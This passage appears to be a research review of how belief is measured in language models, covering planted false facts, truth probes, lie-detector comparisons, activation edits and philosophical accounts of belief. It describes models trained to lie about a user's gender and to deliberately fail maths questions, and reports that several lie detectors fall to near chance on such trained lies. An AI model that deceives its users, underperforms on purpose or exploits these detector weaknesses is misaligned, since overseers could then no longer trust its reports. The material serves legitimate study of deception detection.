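In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction could separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. These "adversarial" probes identified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed all the falsehoods about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

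The planted true facts are an important control because, without them, a probe could succeed by detecting recent training on synthetic text instead of falsity. When the researchers left them out, the probes caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events.

Even with this control, Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a planted fact differently without disbelieving it. The probe's direction partly matched features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to what is normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected their style.

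The planted facts that went undetected are also weaker evidence of deep belief than they seem. They concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model may have held no contrary information for a probe to find.

### Planting many facts in one model

Document training requires a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a tagged part of its prompt. They measured how often it acted on an unfamiliar fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 86% after training on documents about 10,000 other facts. The model still abandoned the fact when challenged more often than models trained on documents about the fact itself.

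They then rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the rate further but made it less trustworthy, because the reward targeted the behaviour that the rate measured. A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning had similarly made that reasoning less informative.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a second measure that they had not trained against. They translated activations from the model's middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained models, they appeared as weakly for tagged false facts as for true ones. This suggests that the trained models did not represent the tagged facts as false. However, the words also appeared more weakly than in the original model for false statements outside the tag, so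 part of the drop may reflect a general loss of sensitivity.

### Lies with a verified belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute point out that training a model to say the sky is green does not guarantee this. The model may still believe the sky is blue, but it may instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the answer as a reflex.

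A survey of seven families of existing test models found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Self-reports were unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for such models, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of questions before anyone had trained it to have them.

Cooney and his co-workers trained 13 new models, using seven designs and two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. In one design, the model treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. The researchers first prompted an ordinary model to behave as the design required while reasoning about it explicitly. They then trained it on the resulting reasoning and answers, without the prompt.

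To verify the beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But training had shaped that reasoning too, so it could also have been a reflex. They added unfamiliar tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires a masculine or feminine adjective. The gender models acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. Even a model that held the belief could score below 100%, because some tasks had acceptable answers that did not depend on gender. On 94% of unfamiliar questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming, though this measure again relies on their written reasoning.

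### Lie detectors and model scale

The study compared four detectors. The first was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer and judged whether it had lied. The second, the Apollo probe, was trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, and it read activations from the model's answer. The third, the Did-You-Lie probe, read the activation at the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it had lied. The fourth asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

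The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies they flagged and the share of honest answers they did not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. All four detectors tended to do better with more capable models when a prompt had induced the lies. Across 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability score ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

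Llama 3.3 70B has a lower capability score than Qwen 3.5 4B, so capability is not the same as size. GPT-5.5 Pro's judgements scored 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning, and at least 0.74 on every other model. Part of the trend with capability may arise because more capable models gave the judge more to read.

The other three detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models than on prompted lies:

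| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the researchers had set its cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that cut-off no longer separated lies from honest answers. A developer using the probe would face the same problem unless they had labelled lies with which to reset the cut-off.

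To find out whether training or the type of lie caused the decline, Cooney and co-workers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender prompt without training it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance, so they seem poor at detecting this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, and the researchers attribute its decline on the trained models to the training. But the prompt contained an instruction to deny knowing the user's gender, so the probe may have detected that an answer followed this instruction, rather than that it was a lie. The probe had also failed when true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

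GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. They acknowledge that the test is also circular in a wider sense, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some setting. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tested a new probe on the same designs, likewise counted only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning. The results on scale also cover only prompted lies, so trained lies may not become easier to detect as models improve.

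### Changing the state that a probe reads

Researchers can plant a belief in a model to test whether a measure detects it, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the internal state being measured. To test that, they can alter the state and check whether the model's answers and actions change as expected if the belief were different.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, planted beliefs in a language model playing repeated games. In each round, the model and an opponent both choose A or B, and their choices determine the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. They trained a linear probe to read that probability from the model's activation just before it chose. To plant a different estimate, they added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activation. For comparison, they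 recorded how the model played when the opponent actually played A with a different probability.

Suppose that playing A scores six points if the opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while playing B always scores three. A is better if the opponent plays A more than half the time. A model might choose A 90% of the time against an opponent who usually plays A, and 10% against one who usually plays B. If shifting the model's activation towards its value for the second opponent lowers its choice of A from 90% to 60%, the choice has moved three-eighths of the way to 10%. This would count as a success in the experiment, but so would a drop from 90% to 89%.

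In the actual games, the intervention moved the model's play in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a version of poker, it moved gpt-oss-20B's play in the right direction in only about 50% of trials.

An effect like this can occur without the belief. For example, the intervention might just make the model more likely to say "A". Payoffs varied between games, so the same belief should favour A in some and B in others, and a constant push towards A would produce the right choice only about half the time. This makes the 70% more convincing, unless the model tends to copy its opponent, in which case a push towards the letter "A" would look like a changed belief whatever the payoffs were.

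A weak effect is also ambiguous, because in some games a belief about the opponent should not change the model's choice. In the example game that Sobotka and colleagues give, B earns at least 7.9 points and A at most 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If payoffs are random, about half of all games of this form have one action that is always better. A model that acted perfectly on its beliefs might then move in the expected direction in only half of those games, by chance, and in all of the others, for a total of 75%.

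The probe's direction may also differ from the one the model uses. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a simple grid. The model's activations over the last 12 tokens of its reasoning predicted fairly well how firmly it had settled on a move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all 12 activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

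By contrast, when Okcu and colleagues added a sentence in favour of a different move to the written reasoning, the model changed its choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it had favoured its original choice. After the activation edits, the model may have recovered its original choice from the rest of the reasoning, so they do not conclude that it ignores the information they decoded.

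### Whether planted beliefs resemble ordinary ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted belief may differ from one acquired in ordinary training, and there is some evidence that it does. When Slocum and colleagues trained models only on documents about one fact, the models' activations carried traces of that fact even on unrelated web pages. With ordinary web pages and a special prefix added to the training documents, models brought up the planted subject much less often, but still somewhat more often than the original model did. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on documents about a single false fact also made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones.

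These differences could bias a test in either direction. The training may leave traces that make a planted belief easier to detect than an ordinary one, but it may also disrupt a probe that would otherwise work. Planting true facts by the same method helps to separate these effects from the effect of the belief being false, as it did for the adversarial probes.

Another reply is that document training resembles the first phase of ordinary training, in which a model also learns by predicting text. If models acquire ordinary beliefs this way, planted ones may form similarly. But Slocum and colleagues found that labelling every document as false weakened only the egregious beliefs. A person who read 40,000 articles marked as false would probably not believe them, so this kind of learning may be closer to absorbing text than to judging evidence. The same could be true of ordinary training. Planted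 beliefs would then be realistic, but "belief" would be a less apt word for both planted and ordinary ones.

Researchers can also use beliefs that a model already has instead of planting new ones. The organisers of a lie-detection competition, described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, identified such beliefs by repeated questioning, much as von Klinski and colleagues did for default beliefs. This works for ordinary facts, but it relies on the model's own reports, which are least reliable for the hidden goals that developers most want to detect. Cooney and co-workers note that there are no real examples of highly capable models strategically lying about such goals. Researchers therefore cannot yet check whether the examples they create by planting goals are realistic.

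## When a reading counts as a belief

A measure can detect a planted fact even if the state it detects is not a belief. The model may store the fact without acting on it, or the measure may respond to something that merely accompanies the fact. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for deciding when an internal state is enough like a belief to count as one. The two philosophers had earlier found that truth probes failed on negated statements, and they proposed the standards partly in response.

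### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Suppose a language model is navigating a maze drawn in text. A locked door blocks the exit, and the model must collect a key to get through. A truth probe scores the statement "The door is locked" at 0.9.

The accuracy standard requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help explain why it performs well. In the maze, researchers could compare locked and open doors, and the probe would fail if it gave both about the same score. But if the maze shows a locked door as D and an open one as O, the probe could pass by detecting the letter instead of a belief about the door. The standard is also a poor guide to false beliefs, unless researchers have planted them.

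Coherence requires a probe's readings on related statements to be consistent with each other. If "The door is locked" scores 0.9, "The door is not locked" should score about 0.1, and "The door is locked and the key is in the corner" should score no more than 0.9. Coherence alone is not enough for a reading to count as a belief, as the failures of contrast-consistent search showed.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. The maze probe would fail this standard if it couldn't separate true from false statements about capital cities, or if its direction had to be reversed to do so. The reason is mainly practical, since researchers want to read beliefs on subjects where they can't check the answers. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject might still have beliefs, but no single decoding method would reveal them.

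The use standard requires the model to rely on the state as a belief. Suppose researchers change the activations so that the reading for "the door is locked" falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The model should then head for the door instead of the key. If its route stays the same, the reading fails the standard. If it starts moving at random, that shows only that the change disrupted the model. This standard is the hardest to test because how a model acts on a belief depends on its goals. A model trying to escape and one trying to trap a companion would act differently on the same belief about the door.

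All four criteria are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation. They looked inside models because they thought models offered little behaviour to interpret, since a model couldn't collect winnings on a bet and did no long-term planning. That reason is weaker now that models act as agents over many steps, because researchers can compare a reading with what the model does next.

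### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues made this comparison in a real version of the maze, a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, gpt-oss-20b saw the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

The researchers trained separate probes for the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together these gave a probability for every possible state of the game. To work out how much the model valued each state, they reasoned backwards from its moves, assuming that it tended to choose moves that led to states it valued. They then calculated:

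gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the actual move

Suppose the probes give a 90% chance that the door is locked. A step towards the key is worth 5 if the door is locked and 4 if it is open, while a step towards the door is worth 2 if it is locked and 10 if it is open. The expected values are 4.9 for the key and 2.8 for the door. A model that steps towards the door therefore has a gap of 2.1. A model that steps towards the key has a gap of zero, even if the door is open, because the gap measures only whether the step is consistent with the decoded belief.

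The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues do not report how often the model acted against its decoded belief, and it can't be calculated from these averages, because many small gaps can produce the same average as a few large ones.

They questioned the model in separate runs. For all three moves into walls that they checked this way, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases its answers about the surrounding walls, the key and the door all remained correct. However, the model may answer a question with information that it did not use when it chose its move.

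A gap could mean that the reading is poor. After reasoning, the position probe identified the exact square only 13% of the time in states it had not seen in training. But the gap was slightly larger, at 0.288, in the decisions where every probe was right about the grid, so the probes' mistakes about the grid do not explain it. Even in those decisions, the readings could differ from what the model believes if the model has misread the grid.

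The estimated values are a more serious weakness. In unfamiliar states, they predicted only 29% of moves without reasoning and 45% after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the estimates are wrong, a move that fits the model's actual values will look inconsistent. The gap may also have shrunk after reasoning partly because the estimates fitted those moves better.

If the reading and the values are both sound, the model may have made a poor decision from a belief it uses, or the representation may be idle, meaning that it is present in the activations but doesn't affect the choice. A poor decision is compatible with belief, but an idle representation fails the standard of use. The activation edits in this study had little effect, and they don't distinguish the two cases because they targeted the model's preferred move rather than its representation of the grid. A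 better test would change the decoded state of the door from locked to open. If the model uses the representation, this edit should change its moves only where the door matters. No change at all would suggest that the representation is idle, but it could also mean that the edit missed the relevant activations.

### Predicting answers from one degree of belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for evidence of belief without examining the models' internals. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For every case, each model answered 16 prompts in separate runs. It estimated how likely the event was in three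 of them and made a decision in the other 13, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

Their statistical model assumes that one hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers. It stands for the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision:

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 1.4 and β is 2, the probability of "yes" is 20% at a belief of 0.2, 50% at about 0.33, and 80% at 0.5.

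Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, while weaker models were less predictable. The predictions for capable models were still accurate when the researchers tested them on a way of posing the decision and a setting that they had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

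The researchers also posed the same decision in three ways. They told the model to say yes if the probability was at least a third, offered a bet that won two points or lost one, or penalised a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. An agent that maximised its expected score would use the same cut-off each time. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

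These results support describing models as having beliefs, because a single number explains many different choices. If a model's estimate that the door is locked predicts which bets it accepts and whether it fetches the key, then "it believes the door is locked" is a useful description, whatever its activations look like. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) had found that the evidence for models having degrees of confidence was inconclusive, and had questioned the usual ways of measuring them. Smolin and Wilder partly answer that doubt with their finding that, in their best models, one stated probability accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

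Predictability does not show how a model arrives at its answers. The prompts asked for reasoning first, so the model may have worked out a new estimate each time instead of using one it already had. The method also can't detect consistent pretence. A model that understated a patient's risk in all 16 answers would look as coherent as an honest one, and z would measure the belief it was pretending to hold. Every decision was a single choice about a yes-or-no fact. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

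### The model's belief or the character's

Suppose the model in the maze is playing a wizard who is convinced the door is open. The model outputs that claim, but the probe still gives 0.9 to "The door is locked". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports what happened to probe readings when models played 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler.

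The researchers got the model to take on each role with a system prompt, with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, or by training it on 300 answers in character. A more intensive method, character training, taught the model from a written account of the character's outlook and from self-descriptions it wrote in character. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it express harmful views much more widely. The narrow behaviour in this case was giving harmful medical advice.

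The test statements were falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. The researchers also had the model assert each falsehood, then challenged it or set a task that depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
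|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The falsehoods in the last row were different, many of them about atrocities or AI dominance, so that row is only roughly comparable with the others. A model trained on in-character answers gave the character's identity 98% of the time, but it usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. This looks more like acting than belief. Prompts and biographical facts also had shallow effects. They lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including true ones, but least for the character's false beliefs.

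The researchers warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. This matters here because old books state the existence of the aether as fact, so a model playing Darwin should assign a higher probability to such a sentence. As a partial check, they trained a probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from those he would reject, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the truth probe. Models trained on answers in character also defended statements with high truth scores about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for those with low scores. The link is weak, and likelihood could also explain it, since a model may defend whatever sounds plausible.

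Even an accurate probe would not establish whose belief it had measured. Von Klinski and colleagues defined the model's default belief as the ordinary assistant's position. Philosophers have proposed several other candidates for the believer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider this kind of view alongside two others that identify the mind with a persona.

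Researchers can test how much these candidates differ in practice. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then sampled five estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage came before them. Estimates from one passage still helped to predict estimates from another, so a model's beliefs in different conversations overlap but are not identical.

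In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the character itself may have beliefs. They compare a chatbot's character with a queen played by a woman named Roberta in Dungeons and Dragons. We can predict the queen's moves by attributing beliefs to her, but she is not a second mind alongside Roberta's. Roberta's beliefs about how the queen would behave explain the same moves, as well as what happens when Roberta stops playing. Keeling and Street think that a language model has no equivalent of Roberta. They cite early evidence that, outside conversations, chatbots' models produce text with no coherent psychology behind it. If so, the character would be the only thing in the system with beliefs.

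The role-play results count somewhat against Keeling and Street's view. When a model speaks as Darwin but the probe still scores the aether as false, and the model drops the claim under challenge, something other than the Darwin character seems to be tracking the facts. Keeling and Street could reply that this is the default assistant, which is also a character, or that stored facts do not make a mind. A character whose false claims held up under challenge and guided later reasoning, as many such claims did after character training, would fit their view better.

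Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting character is an illusion, because different computers may process successive replies and only the text of the conversation connects them. Keeling and Street answer that the text is enough to sustain a lasting character if later replies depend on earlier ones as a person's later thoughts depend on earlier ones. The dispute affects claims that a model has changed its mind between one reply and the next, but not probe readings taken at one moment, since Birch allows that a model could have momentary mental states.

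### What each view would accept as evidence

One long-standing view is that a belief is an internal representation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel as judging this to be probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both representations and dispositions to act, and find the evidence about action less decisive. Supporters of the representational view would accept a probe reading that met the four standards, especially the one requiring evidence that changing the state changes behaviour in the right way. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, says that evidence that models succeed entirely by memorising and looking up text would count against this view. The main difficulty for the view is that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could examine a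 brain.

Interpretationists hold that having a belief means behaving in a way the belief predicts well. For them, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence of belief, and a probe is at most a way to find the mechanism. If the model in the maze consistently acted as though the door were open, an interpretationist would say it believed that, even if a probe gave 0.9 to "locked". The usual objection is that, on a simple version of this view, even a thermometer might have beliefs, so some interpretationists add further conditions. With Chalmers's term "quasi-belief", researchers can study the pattern of behavior without deciding whether it amounts to belief in any fuller sense.

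Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "believes" and "knows" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about correlations between tokens. On this view, the maze model could have beliefs about the word "locked" but not about the door.

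The argument from training is weak. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a fallacy to infer what a trained system does from its training objective, and they note that later training adds other objectives. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly note that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things.

Shanahan's warning is harder to dismiss, because a measure can work well and still have a misleading name. "Belief" suggests a single subject with settled opinions, which the role-play results do not support. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects that picture, along with the opposite error that models merely manipulate symbols. It grants that models have substantial functional understanding in some domains, but finds that they lack bodies, continuous learning and the kind of stable internal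 state that human-like understanding would need. Evidence that a model retained what it had learned across conversations would answer part of that objection, whereas a more accurate probe would not address it.
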